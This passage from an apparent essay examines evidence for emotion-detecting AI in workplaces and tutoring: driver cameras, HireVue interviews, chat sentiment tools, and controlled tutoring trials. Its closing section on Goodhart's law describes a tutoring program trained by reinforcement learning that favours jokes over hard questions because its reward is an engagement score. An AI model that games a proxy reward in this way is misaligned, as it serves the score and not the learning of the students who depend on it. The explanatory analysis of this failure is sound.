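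Patent filings show that technology companies are interested in these tools, but not how many employers use them. Most patents never become products. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) lists filings by Microsoft for recording expressions in meetings, by Amazon for tracking emotion in the voice and by Nvidia for inferring it from audio. Meta has patented a wearable device that analyzes its wearer's emotions.

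*Emotion AI will not fix workplace* draws on an analysis of 229 vendors that offer emotion AI for employment, but the analysis does not count the employers that buy it. The Irish Times reports a figure from Gartner, a consulting firm, for large American companies that monitor employees. The newspaper does not explain how Gartner got the figure, which also covers location tracking and keystroke logging. Neither number shows what share of workers have their emotions read.

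### Cameras in trucks and buses

The most detailed public test of driver cameras took place on a closed track in Virginia. In *AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing*, Camden, Soccolich and colleagues (2023) fitted one truck with three commercial cameras. A single driver repeatedly made phone calls, texted and followed another car too closely, by day, at twilight and at night. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each camera warned the driver, with about 39 trials per behavior.

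| Behavior | Motive | Samsara | Lytx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 95 | 38 | 28 |
| Texting with the phone held up | 92 | 47 | 18 |
| Texting with the phone in the lap | 53 | 15 | 8 |
| Following too closely | 67 | 18 | 28 |

Two of the three products failed in most trials to detect even a phone held to the driver's ear. Lighting explains some of the missed detections. The Lytx camera gave a warning in 73 percent of the daytime calls and in none of the calls made at other times.

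Motive paid for the test and chose which behaviors to test, although the researchers designed the procedure. The researchers did not examine false alarms in depth, so a camera that sounded its alarm constantly would have scored 100 percent. The products may have improved since the test in spring 2023.

The track test did not cover drowsiness. Eyelid movement is among the most promising signs of it. Seeing Machines claims in *The truth about driver fatigue and distraction solutions* that its cameras reduce fatigue-related incidents by more than 90 percent when staff at a monitoring center check the alarms and notify the fleet manager.

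An Australian trucking company that used the cameras between 2011 and 2015 did record a drop of that size. The system logged 56 fatigue events per 1,000 hours of driving while it ran silently. The rate fell to about 18 when the system alerted drivers with a sound and a vibrating seat, and to 1.3 when the company was also told about each event. After statistical adjustment, the total reduction was 94 percent.

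An event counted only if a trained reviewer confirmed on video that the driver's eyes were closed for at least 1.5 seconds. That is a much firmer reference label than an annotator's impression of boredom. But the reviewers worked for Seeing Machines, which also paid for the analysis. There was also no comparison fleet, and the fleet's operator may have changed its rosters or health programs over the same years. The records did not include crashes, so they show that drivers closed their eyes less often but not how many crashes this prevented.

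A correct reading is also no use if nobody acts on it. In 2023, a Greyhound bus veered onto the ramp of an Illinois rest area at nearly 2 a.m. and hit three parked trucks, killing three passengers. Lockridge (2025) reports in *Driver Monitoring Tech Won’t Prevent Crashes Without Fleet Oversight* that Greyhound's cameras had recorded 71 risky events by that driver in the previous year, and that his scores put him among the company's 20 worst drivers. Greyhound had rules against tampering with the cameras but none on using them to improve driving. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, listed the driver's fatigue and the missing policies among the safety problems it found.

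A single case chosen because it ended in a crash can't show that the score predicted the crash. Greyhound would have to compare crash rates among its worst-scoring drivers and the rest over a long period. If an ordinary driver had a 1 percent chance of a serious crash each year and the 20 worst-scoring drivers each had a 3 percent chance, those 20 would still have no serious crashes in about 54 percent of years (0.97 to the 20th power). After such a year, a safety manager could easily decide that the score was useless, even though those drivers did have three times the ordinary risk.

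### Tone of voice on service calls

The insurer MetLife monitors the pitch and tone of its call center agents, according to The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*. The same article describes Patty, a chatbot in Burger King employees' headsets that evaluates how friendly their interactions are. KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) describes Patty more narrowly, as tracking whether cashiers neglect to say "please" and "thank you".

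Anyone with the recording can check whether a cashier said "please". Friendliness has to be inferred, because a cashier can say "please" in a tone that offends the customer, or be warm without using the word. If Burger King reports a count of polite words, it claims only what the software detected, but to report a friendliness score it needs evidence that customers find high-scoring cashiers friendlier.

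Listeners' impressions of a voice often differ from what the speaker feels, which is one of the main problems with reading emotion from the voice. Service work avoids this problem because an employer that wants customers to feel well treated may care more about how an agent sounds than how the agent feels, so perceived emotion can be a reasonable target. But the customer's impression is the one that matters, and a hired annotator may hear the call differently.

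Customer ratings are the obvious check on a tone score, provided the comparison is fair. An agent who handles rejected insurance claims will probably get worse ratings and sound tenser than one who updates addresses. Across such calls, a tone score could correlate with customer satisfaction only because both depend on the customer's problem. A better test would compare agents who are randomly assigned the same kinds of calls.

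The number of calls also matters. Suppose that lasting differences between agents account for 5 percent of the variation in tone scores, and that the rest depends on the call. The reliability of an agent's average over *n* calls is then

*reliability* = 0.05*n* / (1 + 0.05(*n* − 1))

That gives .05 for one call, .51 for 20 calls and .84 for 100. A supervisor who judges an agent on one call with a bad score is mostly judging that call rather than the agent. Averaging many calls would solve that problem, but it would not help an agent whose accent lowers every score.

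The Decoder gives no error rate for either company's tool. Tech Brew, which also covered them, concludes that AI workplace surveillance is spreading before there is strong evidence that it improves work.

### HireVue and the faces of job applicants

HireVue sells software for video interviews, in which applicants answer questions on a webcam. Its algorithms once used facial expressions, speech and intonation to assign traits to applicants. According to EPIC (2021), the company claimed to measure "cognitive ability", "psychological traits", "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes". An employer could use the results to screen applicants, so the relevant test was whether people with higher scores went on to do the job better.

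On November 6, 2019, EPIC filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. According to EPIC's summary (2019), the complaint accused HireVue of unfair and deceptive practices, including falsely denying that it used facial recognition. Part of the dispute may have been over the meaning of "facial recognition", which often refers to identifying a person, while HireVue's software interpreted expressions.

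EPIC's complaint also alleged, according to Bloomberg Law, that HireVue collected thousands of biometric data points on each candidate and fed them into secret algorithms that determined "employability". EPIC argued that in some cases the algorithms were secret even to HireVue, so applicants could not know how the company used their data or meaningfully consent. These were an opponent's allegations, but outsiders did lack a way to check the scores against job performance.

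HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis. *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (Maurer, 2021) reports that the company had stopped using it in March 2020, four months after the complaint. HireVue said its internal research showed that language analysis had become more predictive and that "visual analysis no longer significantly added value to the assessments".

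HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, gave a somewhat different explanation in a press report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. He said facial analysis "was adding some value for customers, but it wasn't worth the concern," and acknowledged that the public outcry had played a part. The two explanations are compatible if the added value was small, but nobody outside the company can tell how small it was without the research behind those explanations.

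HireVue's statement also leaves open whether faces had ever predicted job performance. Suppose that a language score correlates with performance at .30 and a face score at .15, and that the two scores correlate with each other at .50. The share of variation in performance that both explain together is

(.30² + .15² − 2 × .30 × .15 × .50) / (1 − .50²) = .09

The language score alone also explains 9 percent (.30²). In this invented case, the face score is related to performance but adds nothing, because whatever it picks up is already in the applicant's words. It's equally possible that HireVue's face scores had no relation to performance at all. Either way, HireVue had a strong commercial reason to defend facial analysis and still concluded that it could do without it, which is fairly good evidence that the cameras had added little.

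HireVue also hired an outside firm, O'Neil Risk Consulting, to audit its algorithms, and said the audit found no bias. An algorithm can treat all groups equally and still be poor at choosing good employees, so a bias audit can't replace a comparison with job performance.

HireVue kept its other methods. Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* describes the company as analyzing the text and vocal tone of interviews. The American Civil Liberties Union has since alleged that HireVue and its client Intuit denied a promotion to a deaf employee on Intuit's accessibility team, whose rejection email advised her to "practice active listening". Both companies dispute the claims, according to The Decoder.

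### A chart of several sales hires

Other vendors continued to analyze faces. Scientific American reports that Airtame, a company with about 100 employees, used interview software from the German firm Retorio. Applicants recorded 60-second answers to two or three questions. The software analyzed their faces, voices and words, estimated five personality traits and ranked the candidates by how well their profiles fitted the job.

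Mark Gray, the Airtame executive who introduced the system, said that the profiling worked. His evidence was a chart of several recent sales hires, in which those who had scored higher in conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness performed best. A few hires can't settle the question. Even if the five traits were unrelated to performance and to one another, at least three would rise with performance half the time (16 of 32 equally likely combinations of rising and falling).

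Airtame also could not know how the rejected applicants would have performed. If managers saw the scores before judging the new employees, the scores might have influenced their judgments. A fair trial would score all the applicants, hide the scores while the company hired in its usual way, and compare the scores with the new employees' performance a year later. It would need far more hires than a company of 100 people makes in a year, so Retorio could more easily run it across many customers.

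### Amused, determined and interested

For *The Rise of Emotional Surveillance* (The Atlantic, May 2026), the journalist Ellen Cushing tried the program MorphCast during a meeting with her boss. According to The Decoder, it classified her facial expressions as generally "amused", "determined" and "interested", though occasionally "impatient".

Most people in most meetings are probably all four at some point, so such a summary would be hard to prove wrong. To test it, a researcher could ask participants at random moments how they feel and compare their answers with the program's labels for those moments. Labels that suit almost everyone would look accurate in that comparison, so the test should also check whether each person's answers match their own labels better than labels shuffled among the people in the meeting.

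The office-rental company WeWork once considered monitoring moods in its co-working spaces with cameras and microphones. The Irish Times reports that the company's prototype wasn't good at recognizing a happy worker and gave a high score for an uncomfortable smile. WeWork never put the idea into practice.

Averaging scores across a whole meeting might make them more reliable than one participant's score, but most meetings are too small for this to help much. If a meeting influenced faces and feelings as strongly as the pictures did in the earlier FaceReader example, the correlation would rise from .20 for one person to only .57 for a group of six. A correlation of .57 could help a company compare many meetings over a year, but a manager could not use the group's score to identify which of the six colleagues had lost interest.

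### Stress sensors in office chairs

The furniture maker Framery has tested office chairs with sensors that, according to The Decoder, can measure heart rate, breathing rate and nervousness. A company can check heart rate and breathing rate against medical equipment, but it has no comparable instrument for nervousness. The laboratory studies of bodily signals give little reason to think a chair could identify it.

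Learning a person's normal readings could help, but in an office with shared desks, the chair would have to identify who is sitting in it or compare everyone with the same average.

The right test would be to ask workers several times a day, for some weeks, how strained they felt, and check whether the sensor predicted their answers better than the calendar did. The calendar is the comparison because some strain is predictable from the date, as when an accountant is under more pressure in the week the annual report is due. If the sensor passed, the employer could check whether teams with higher readings later took more sick leave.

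### Mood and bullying in workplace chat

Products such as Aware, which connects to the messaging service Slack, use sentiment analysis to classify the tone of internal messages, and employers can follow a team's average. According to Green (2026) in *Employee listening*, the main limitation is that the analysis can flag a drop in a team's tone but can't show whether workload, a manager or a reorganization caused it. Keyia Burton, an analyst at Gartner, advises employers to combine the analysis with direct questions.

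Others expect more from the data. Anna Tavis of New York University told Green that surveys are inaccurate one-time snapshots and that data from collaboration tools will replace much of what surveys do. In Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026), Benjamin Granger, a psychologist at the survey company Qualtrics, says that large language models can now identify how people feel about particular issues and how strongly. He expects that employers who combine surveys, written comments and records of behavior will better predict who will perform well or leave.

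Granger may well be right about combining sources, but chat analysis, like HireVue's facial analysis, has to add something to what the employer already knows. The earlier results on social media posts are a reason for caution, especially since people writing to colleagues under their own names have more reason to hide their emotions. A team's score could depend on its members' dialect as well as on how they feel.

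Staff turnover could be used to check measures of sentiment, though slowly. Robin Erickson of The Conference Board, a business research group, gives Green the example of turnover rising from 8 to 10 percent. In a company of 500, 40 people would leave one year and 50 the next. A difference at least that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. The company would need about 1,600 employees to distinguish such a rise from ordinary variation. To find out whether falling sentiment predicts departures, a vendor would have to pool results from hundreds of teams.

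Bullying is easier to check than morale because people can reread the message that the software flagged. In *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?*, Dunham (2026) reports that vendors such as Smarsh and Global Relay market tools that look for misconduct in workplace messages. Christopher To, who teaches human resource management at Rutgers University, sees an advantage in software that can follow a manager's messages to many subordinates over years. He warns that harsh language may be a joke between friends or someone setting a legitimate boundary, and he wants people to review the results.

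To also urges employers to ask vendors for error rates, ideally with outside verification. Reviewing the flagged messages reveals false alarms but not missed bullying. Estimating how much bullying the software misses would also require reading a random sample of unflagged messages, and even that would not cover anything said in person.

Employers can also use the same data for different decisions. Twenty-six Meta employees allege that the company calculated productivity scores from their keystrokes, screens, messages and emails, then used the scores to choose whom to lay off in 2026. A federal judge declined to stop the layoffs but said the case raised "serious questions", according to Human Resources Director. The suit concerns productivity scores, but an employer could just as easily use sentiment scores from the same messages to choose whom to lay off.

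### Safety and early notice of overload

Employers have their strongest case for monitoring attention when a lapse can kill someone. In November 2023, a truck on Interstate 70 failed to slow for a line of traffic, and the collision killed six people. Truckers News' *NTSB* reports that investigators blamed the driver's inattention and noted that the truck had no driver monitoring system. FreightWaves' *NTSB to Feds* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that regulators require such systems in trucks.

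The evidence broadly supports this case. The cameras look for visible behavior, a person can verify an alarm in seconds, and a false alarm usually just annoys the driver briefly. Besides the Australian fleet, Camden and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which safety-related events fell by 37 to 60 percent in four fleets that combined driver monitoring with coaching. But the Virginia test shows that products with similar descriptions can perform very differently, so a fleet can't assume that the camera it buys will work as well as the one in a favorable study. The success of eyelid cameras is also not evidence that software can read stress from an office worker's face.

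The case for using software to detect overload early is weaker, though not unreasonable. Employees often hide strain, an annual survey may come too late, and a manager can miss the signs in someone who works from home. Suppose that 10 of 100 employees are overloaded, and that software flags 7 of them along with 18 of the other 90. If a manager then asks all 25 in private about their workload, 7 overloaded employees may get help, and the other 18 will have answered an unnecessary question.

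But if the flags reach the person who decides on promotions, 18 people may look unable to cope when they are coping well. Jeffrey Stanton, a professor of information studies at Syracuse University, told The Irish Times that cameras that track expressions could be useful as long as employers don't use them for "negative feedback". The 18 mistaken flags are a good reason for that condition, but employees can't easily check whether their employer is keeping to it. *Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023), based on interviews with 15 American workers, found that participants regarded emotion AI as a deep violation of their privacy.

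A manager could also survey all 100 people about overload. The software then helps only with employees who would not mention their overload in the survey but would admit it if approached individually. There may be a fair number of these employees, and researchers could count them in a trial.

Employers can often see overload from overtime, unused vacation or a growing backlog of cases, without inferring anyone's feelings. Such records are easier to verify than a stress score, but an employer who misunderstands the job can misread them too. The Decoder cites a 2022 New York Times investigation that found social workers at UnitedHealth got lower ratings because their keyboards were inactive while they talked to patients.

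## Trials in which a tutor, teacher or manager acts on the reading

These trials measure whether people do better when a tutor, teacher or manager acts on the reading. The results can differ from those of accuracy tests, which check only whether the reading matches a label. A weak detector can help students if false alarms do them little harm. Even a perfect detector is useless, though, if nobody has a good response to the state it detects.

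### When a weak detector is good enough

Suppose a tutoring program reminds a student to pay attention whenever it detects mind wandering. A share *p* of the reminders come at the right moment, and each of these gains her *B* seconds of learning. The rest interrupt her for nothing and cost *C* seconds each. The average gain per reminder is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is positive when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). If a well-timed reminder gains 60 seconds and a mistimed one loses 15, reminders produce a net gain as long as more than one alarm in five is right.

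When researchers ran GuruTutor's mind wandering detector live in a classroom, 32 percent of its alarms were right, compared with the 27 percent expected by chance. The table combines those rates with invented figures for the seconds gained or lost per alarm.

| Response | Gain if right | Cost if false | Average with a perfect detector | Average with GuruTutor's detector | Average with random timing |
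|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick reminder | 60 | 15 | +60 | +9 | +5 |
| Long quiz question | 60 | 60 | +60 | −22 | −28 |
| Reminder that students ignore | 0 | 15 | 0 | −10 | −11 |

With this detector, the quick reminder is worth giving, but the quiz question isn't. Quick reminders at random moments would also help, though. If a share *b* of random alarms are right, the detector itself adds (*p* − *b*)(*B* + *C*), which here is .05 × 75, or just under 4 seconds. In a trial that compared this tutor with one that gave no reminders, all 9 seconds would appear to come from the detector.

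Finding a good response can be hard even when the reading is right. *I Feel Your Pain*, a review by D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues of tutors that respond to emotion, cites research on telling students how relevant mathematics is to their lives. Students who were weak in mathematics found this threatening and valued the subject less. A tutor that correctly detected boredom in such a student could make things worse by telling them that mathematics is relevant.

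In two experiments that the review describes, animated characters in an educational game contradicted each other about research methods. The contradictions improved learning only when they confused the learner. A tutor that cleared up confusion as soon as it appeared might therefore hinder learning.

### Encouragement, repetition and a fake heartbeat

Affective AutoTutor teaches through conversation and monitors the student's dialogue, face and body movements for signs of boredom, confusion and frustration. It responds with encouragement and adjusts its animated face and tone of voice. If a student seems confused, for example, it attributes the confusion to the material and urges her to keep going.

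In a trial that D'Mello and colleagues summarize, 84 learners were randomly assigned to use either the affective version of AutoTutor or the ordinary one for two half-hour sessions. Learners who knew little about the subject learned more from the affective version, but only in the second session. Those who already knew a lot learned less from it than from the ordinary version in the first session.

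The ordinary AutoTutor did not offer this emotional support, so the trial can't separate the effect of reading students' emotions from the effect of the support itself. A tutor without a camera that said something encouraging every few minutes might have done as well. *Tough Love* reports an experiment in which an animated character gave students positive or negative emotional responses while they read about computers. These responses affected only students with low prior knowledge, the same group that benefited from Affective AutoTutor. That is consistent with the benefit coming from the emotion the tutor displayed rather than from its reading of students' emotions, but it doesn't prove it.

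When its eye tracker found no valid gaze for five seconds, GazeTutor asked the student to pay attention and repeated what she had apparently missed. Each of 48 learners used both this version and one that did not respond to gaze, across four biology topics. They scored higher on deep-reasoning questions after using the reactive version, but did not report more motivation or engagement. Students with high scholastic aptitude gained substantially, while those with low aptitude did somewhat worse.

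Hearing an explanation twice could raise scores even if the student had not missed it the first time. The reading was also crude. Hutt, Krasich and colleagues (2021) point out in *Breaking out of the Lab* that it would misclassify students who closed their eyes to concentrate on the spoken explanation, and would count tracking errors as inattention.

An intervention can work even when the reading is fake. In a 2013 experiment that D'Mello and colleagues describe, learners working on a difficult task heard either a fast or a normal heartbeat that was supposedly their own. On challenging questions, both groups learned more than people who heard nothing, and the speed of the heartbeat made no difference. A company could sell this as biofeedback and truthfully claim that it improves learning, even though it measures nothing.

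### The same help at the wrong moments

Researchers can test whether the reading matters by giving a comparison group the same interventions at moments unrelated to their own state. They can choose those moments at random or copy them from another participant, a method called a yoked control. Booth and colleagues warn that simpler comparisons can fail to separate the benefit of a system's reading from that of extra help or a placebo effect.

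UNC-ITSPOKE, a physics tutor that talks with students, checks their answers for uncertainty. If a student gives the right answer but sounds unsure, the tutor adds an explanation or asks follow-up questions. In a trial, 72 learners each used one of three versions: one that responded to uncertainty, one that never did, and one that gave the extra material at random. The first group learned slightly more than the other two, but the difference was not statistically significant.

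In *Benefits and challenges of real-time uncertainty detection and adaptation* (2011), Forbes-Riley and Litman found that their automated tutor's mistakes in detecting uncertainty had left it with fewer chances to respond. In *Designing and evaluating a wizarded uncertainty-adaptive spoken dialogue tutoring system* (2011), they had a hidden person judge each answer instead of the software. If the tutor helps students when a person judges their uncertainty but not when software does, the detector is the likely problem. If it helps in neither case, better detection alone probably won't fix it.

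Another trial used an animated companion that helped 61 children aged 11 to 13 with a puzzle. The companion imitated some children's expressions and posture after a four-second delay, and made prerecorded movements for the others. The groups did not differ significantly in persistence, frustration or attachment to the companion. But with so few children split among four versions of the companion, the trial could have missed a moderate effect.

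The most encouraging result comes from iTalk2Learn, a program that teaches fractions to children aged 8 to 12. It infers boredom, confusion and frustration from what they say aloud and how they use the program. According to Booth and colleagues, a randomized trial with 77 students gave both groups automatic feedback, but only one group's feedback took emotion into account. Observers recorded half as much boredom and off-task behavior in that group as in the other. Its students also seemed to learn more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

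This is fair evidence that the emotion readings changed how the children behaved. But the readings also helped determine whether feedback appeared discreetly or interrupted the child. If one group was interrupted more often, that could explain some of the difference.

### Explaining soap bubbles

In *Zone out no more*, D'Mello, Mills and colleagues tested a reading program that used eye movements to detect mind wandering. When it detected a lapse, it showed a multiple-choice question about the page and let readers who got it wrong reread the text. Each control reader was paired with a reader in the other group and received the same questions on the same pages. The two groups did equally well on the final test.

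The researchers then compared the partners page by page. The intervention group did better on pages where its members had seemed attentive and their partners had seemed to be mind wandering, but this could just mean that attentive readers remember more. When the roles were reversed, the control group had no such advantage. The questions may have made up for the intervention group's lapses in attention, though failing to find a difference in one subset of pages is weak evidence that they did.

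*Eye-Mind reader* (Mills, Gregg and colleagues, 2020) tested a more demanding response. Participants read 57 screens from an 1895 book about soap bubbles, chosen partly because its mundane subject would encourage mind wandering. If the software classified a reader as mind wandering during a section, it usually prompted her to explain the main idea in her own words. Readers who explained it poorly generally had to reread the section and try again. The final analysis covered 35 pairs of readers. Each pair included a control reader whose interventions were copied from her partner's.

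Right after reading, the groups did equally well. A week later, the group with its own timing averaged 56 percent on factual questions, compared with 53 percent for the control group, and 44 percent on questions requiring inference, compared with 39 percent. Neither difference was significant. Mills and colleagues then dropped the questions on text that came before each pair's first intervention, which made up 19 percent of the total. On the remaining questions, the averages were 58 and 52 percent for factual questions and 45 and 39 percent for inference questions. Both differences were significant (*p* = .03 and .04).

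Dropping those questions is reasonable, since the two groups had been treated identically up to that point. But the benefit is significant only with the questions dropped, and only in two of the eight comparisons between the groups' test scores. The result is promising, but it would need to be repeated with more people to establish a gain.

The readers' explanations test the detector more directly. If it works, readers it flags as mind wandering should explain a section worse than control readers, who were questioned at moments unrelated to their attention. The two groups' first explanations scored almost the same (.498 and .485 out of 1), although the control readers spent longer on theirs. The detector's estimates weren't related to the quality of these explanations either. Readers gave their first explanations before they reread anything, which counts against Mills and colleagues' suggestion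 that rereading had repaired any loss of understanding. The best evidence that the detector's timing helped is that rereading improved explanations about twice as much in the group questioned according to its own attention estimates as in the control group.

Mills and colleagues chose not to question the control group after every section because they expected that much practice to help more than a few well-timed questions. Such a comparison would have been an unfair test of the timing, but it is the obvious one for a school deciding whether to buy eye trackers, since any reading program can ask questions that often without them.

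### Exactly one intervention

Hutt and colleagues ran their 2021 trials in high-school biology classes, using GuruTutor and the cheap eye trackers from the earlier detection studies. They knew that the detector was often wrong, so they designed responses that would do little harm at the wrong moment. The tutor repeated a point or asked a question about it, sometimes used the student's name, and waited at least 90 seconds before intervening again. It never told students that they hadn't been paying attention. Some of the first testers still found it "abrupt", so the researchers changed the wording and added a pause.

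In a first study with 103 students, the detector's estimate of the probability of mind wandering averaged .60 in the ten seconds before an intervention and .10 in the ten seconds after it. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of this drop the tutor caused. High estimates triggered most interventions, and an unusually high estimate tends to be followed by a lower one even without an intervention.

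The second study had the right comparison groups. Of its 184 students, 107 received interventions based on their own eye movements, 41 received them at simulated random times and 36 received none. Each student studied three topics. The first two groups received similar numbers of interventions, averaging about 1.4 per session.

The groups' scores did not differ significantly right after the lessons. Three weeks later, students filled in missing words in a summary of each topic. Students who had used the detector-based version scored higher on this test than both control groups, but only among those with low prior knowledge and only in sessions with exactly one intervention.

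That last condition weakens the result considerably. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but the researchers later divided the detector group by the number of interventions in each session. They left out 155 sessions with none and separated the 83 with one from the 89 with more. Students who received exactly one intervention were probably fairly attentive, whereas the control groups included both attentive and inattentive students. The difference in memory could therefore be due to the students' attentiveness rather than the tutor.

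The researchers also tracked the control students' eyes, so they could have made a fairer comparison by running the detector silently on those students' data to identify the sessions in which it would have intervened exactly once. Forbes-Riley and Litman (2012), in *Adapting to Multiple Affective States in Spoken Dialogue*, report a result with a similar weakness. Motivation rose among the users who had most often received the tutor's response to disengagement, but these users may have differed from the rest from the start.

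### What a win over random timing would show

Neither the two reading trials nor the GuruTutor trials reported a significant learning advantage over randomly timed or copied interventions for their participants as a whole. The benefits they reported were limited to particular pages, questions or students. *From the Lab to the Wild* (Bühler, Bozkir and colleagues, 2024) is therefore generous in citing these trials as demonstrating that automated interventions can reduce mind wandering and support learning.

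The trials were also too small to rule out a useful effect. With 35 people in each group and one score per person, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, it would need about 390 people in each group. A detector only slightly better than random timing can't be expected to produce a large difference, so most of these trials had little chance of detecting its effect.

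If a larger trial found that a detector's timing worked better than random timing, it would show that the reading contains some information about when help is useful, which is a form of predictive validity. It wouldn't show that the information is about mind wandering, because a student who is tired or finds the passage difficult might move her eyes in the same way and benefit from the same question. That difference should matter to a teacher who receives a report that the student "was not paying attention", even if it might not matter to a tutoring company.

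Researchers could also vary the detector's accuracy, for example by replacing a quarter or half of its alarms with random ones. If students learn more because the detector's readings are accurate, they should learn less as more of the alarms become random. Bodonhelyi and colleagues note that the link between detection accuracy and comprehension has been little studied.

The same method would also work for a language-model tutor that adapts its replies to the student's inferred emotion. Half the students could get replies based on their own inferred emotions, and the other half could get replies based on those of another student at the same point in the lesson. Both versions of the tutor would still receive what the student wrote, including messages like "I don't get this", so the comparison would measure what the emotion label adds to an ordinary conversation, which may be very little.

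### Displays for teachers

A teacher's display adds a step, because the teacher has to notice the reading and decide what to do. The Student Engagement Analytics Technology (SEAT) combines facial features with records of students' computer activity and shows the teacher estimates for the whole class and each student. In the one-teacher study mentioned earlier, the teacher used it in one class but not the other, and said that some disengaged students would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Booth and colleagues stress that the study was meant to test whether the display was usable, not whether it caused any improvement.

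It could not have shown a causal effect anyway, since any two classes differ. Students in the same class also influence one another, so 25 of them provide less information than 25 students from different classes. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the class size and *ρ* is the share of the variation that lies between classes. With 25 students per class and an assumed *ρ* of .10, the factor is 3.4. A trial that could reliably detect an improvement of 0.3 standard deviations would then need about 24 classes with the display and 24 without it.

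A good trial would also include classes where the display highlighted students at random. Teachers tend to overlook quiet, average students, and random prompts would direct teachers to them too. If random prompts worked as well as SEAT, schools could get the same benefit without filming anyone. Another group of teachers could see only the computer records, which would show whether the camera added anything.

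### Alarms and coaching at work

The Australian trucking records suggest how much the results depend on the response to a reading rather than the reading itself. The cameras and reviewers identified closed eyes in the same way throughout. Fatigue events fell by about two-thirds with the cab alarm alone, and by about 94 percent when the company was also told about each event, both compared with the period when the system ran silently. Drivers may have slept more because they knew the company would be told, or managers may have changed the shifts of tired drivers.

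A company could test this by randomly choosing which trucks report events to the office, while leaving the cab alarm on in all of them. A control group with randomly timed alarms would be harder to justify, because it would withhold a working alarm from drivers who are falling asleep. It is also less necessary, because reviewers can check on video whether the driver's eyes were closed.

A random control would be easy and fairly harmless for software that coaches call center agents on their tone. Some agents would see a prompt such as "sound warmer" when the software classified their voices as cold. Others would see the same prompts at times copied from a colleague's shift, and a third group would see none. The company could then compare customer ratings, sales and staff turnover. If the copied prompts worked as well as the tailored ones, the benefit would have come from the reminders themselves,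 and the software's analysis of the agents' voices would have added nothing.

Turnover belongs on that list because the company gains from better calls, while call center agents bear much of the harm from false readings, especially if those readings count against them in performance reviews. In a tutoring program, the same student benefits from correct alarms and loses time to false ones. If a call center trial measured only sales, researchers could conclude that the software paid for itself and miss the harm to the agents it scored.

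## What tutors and managers optimize for when the score becomes the goal

In most of those trials, software used its reading to decide when to step in. A tutoring program or a manager can also make the score the goal. The score may then stop working even as a rough measure, because it is often easier to raise the score than to improve what it is meant to measure. This is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his 1975 observation that a pattern found in data tends to break down when people start using it "for control purposes".

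### Hard questions and jokes

Suppose a student's engagement score works like this:

*score = a × state + b × display + error*

The score depends partly on the state the school cares about, such as interest in the lesson, and partly on display, which here means only the part of a student's expression and posture that doesn't come from that state, such as a smile at a joke. A teacher can put an hour of effort into raising either one, and the gain in score depends on how much that hour changes it and how heavily the score weights it. A teacher who wants only a higher score will work on the display whenever that adds more per hour. It often will, since making a lesson more interesting can take a week of preparation, while telling the class to look up takes five seconds.

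Suppose a tutoring program repeatedly chooses between asking a hard question and telling a joke. The question adds 3 points of learning but lowers the engagement score by 1, because the student frowns and goes quiet. The joke adds no learning but raises the score by 2. Many adaptive programs use reinforcement learning, which means they try different actions and come to favor those that produce a higher numerical reward. If the reward is the engagement score, the program will settle on jokes, even if nobody intends this and the camera reads every face correctly.

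Adding learning to the reward helps only if it counts for enough:

| Weight on learning | Reward for the hard question | Reward for the joke | What the program prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | +2 | Joke |
| 25% | 0 | +1.5 | Joke |
| 50% | +1 | +1 | Neither |
| 75% | +2 | +0.5 | Hard question |

The example slightly understates the value of jokes. A joke may help a tired child learn by keeping them at the screen for three more questions. A program rewarded for how much the child learns over the whole session could learn to tell a joke when it would help.

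Data from ordinary lessons might not reveal the problem. Students who like a subject may both smile more and learn more, so scores and learning can rise together across a class even if making a student smile teaches her nothing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem with the length of a chatbot's answers. Informative answers may tend to be long, but training a model to write longer answers doesn't necessarily make them more informative.

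### The top tenth by score

A score can disappoint even if nobody tries to influence it. Suppose a company scores 1,000 employees for engagement and picks the top 100 for a leadership program. Assume that scores and real engagement both follow bell curves and correlate at .30, roughly the link between feeling and expression in the laboratory studies. The top tenth average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on the score. On real engagement, they average

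.30 × 1.75 ≈ 0.53

standard deviations above it. About 29 of the 100 are less engaged than the median employee, and only about 22 belong in the true top tenth. *Embedded Agency* compares this kind of selection to drafting basketball players on height alone.

Among the chosen 100, the correlation between score and real engagement falls to about .13, so the score is nearly useless for ranking them. Stricter selection still helps somewhat, since the top 1 percent by score average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean on real engagement. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls this pattern "benign", because the proxy loses its correlation with the goal but stricter selection still improves the outcome.

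Whether a score can be optimized safely depends on how its errors are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak, according to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). But if very large errors are common enough (the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, and maximizing the score harms the goal. A vendor could look for this problem by checking what its most extreme scores have in common. If they mostly belong to people with unusual faces or bad lighting, selecting more strictly for high scores will mainly select for those features.

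Picking the highest scores from a fixed group is also a mild form of optimization. A program that learns from its score keeps trying new actions and repeats those that raise the score, so it can find scoring errors that no test sample contained.

### When an accurate reading is still the wrong target

Even if software could detect confusion perfectly, a tutor trained to minimize it would avoid anything difficult, which might well reduce learning. In the earlier experiments with contradictory animated characters, only learners who became confused benefited. *Confusion* (D'Mello and Graesser, 2014) reports that those learners also did better on transfer tests, some of which asked them to find flaws in studies quite unlike the ones they had discussed.

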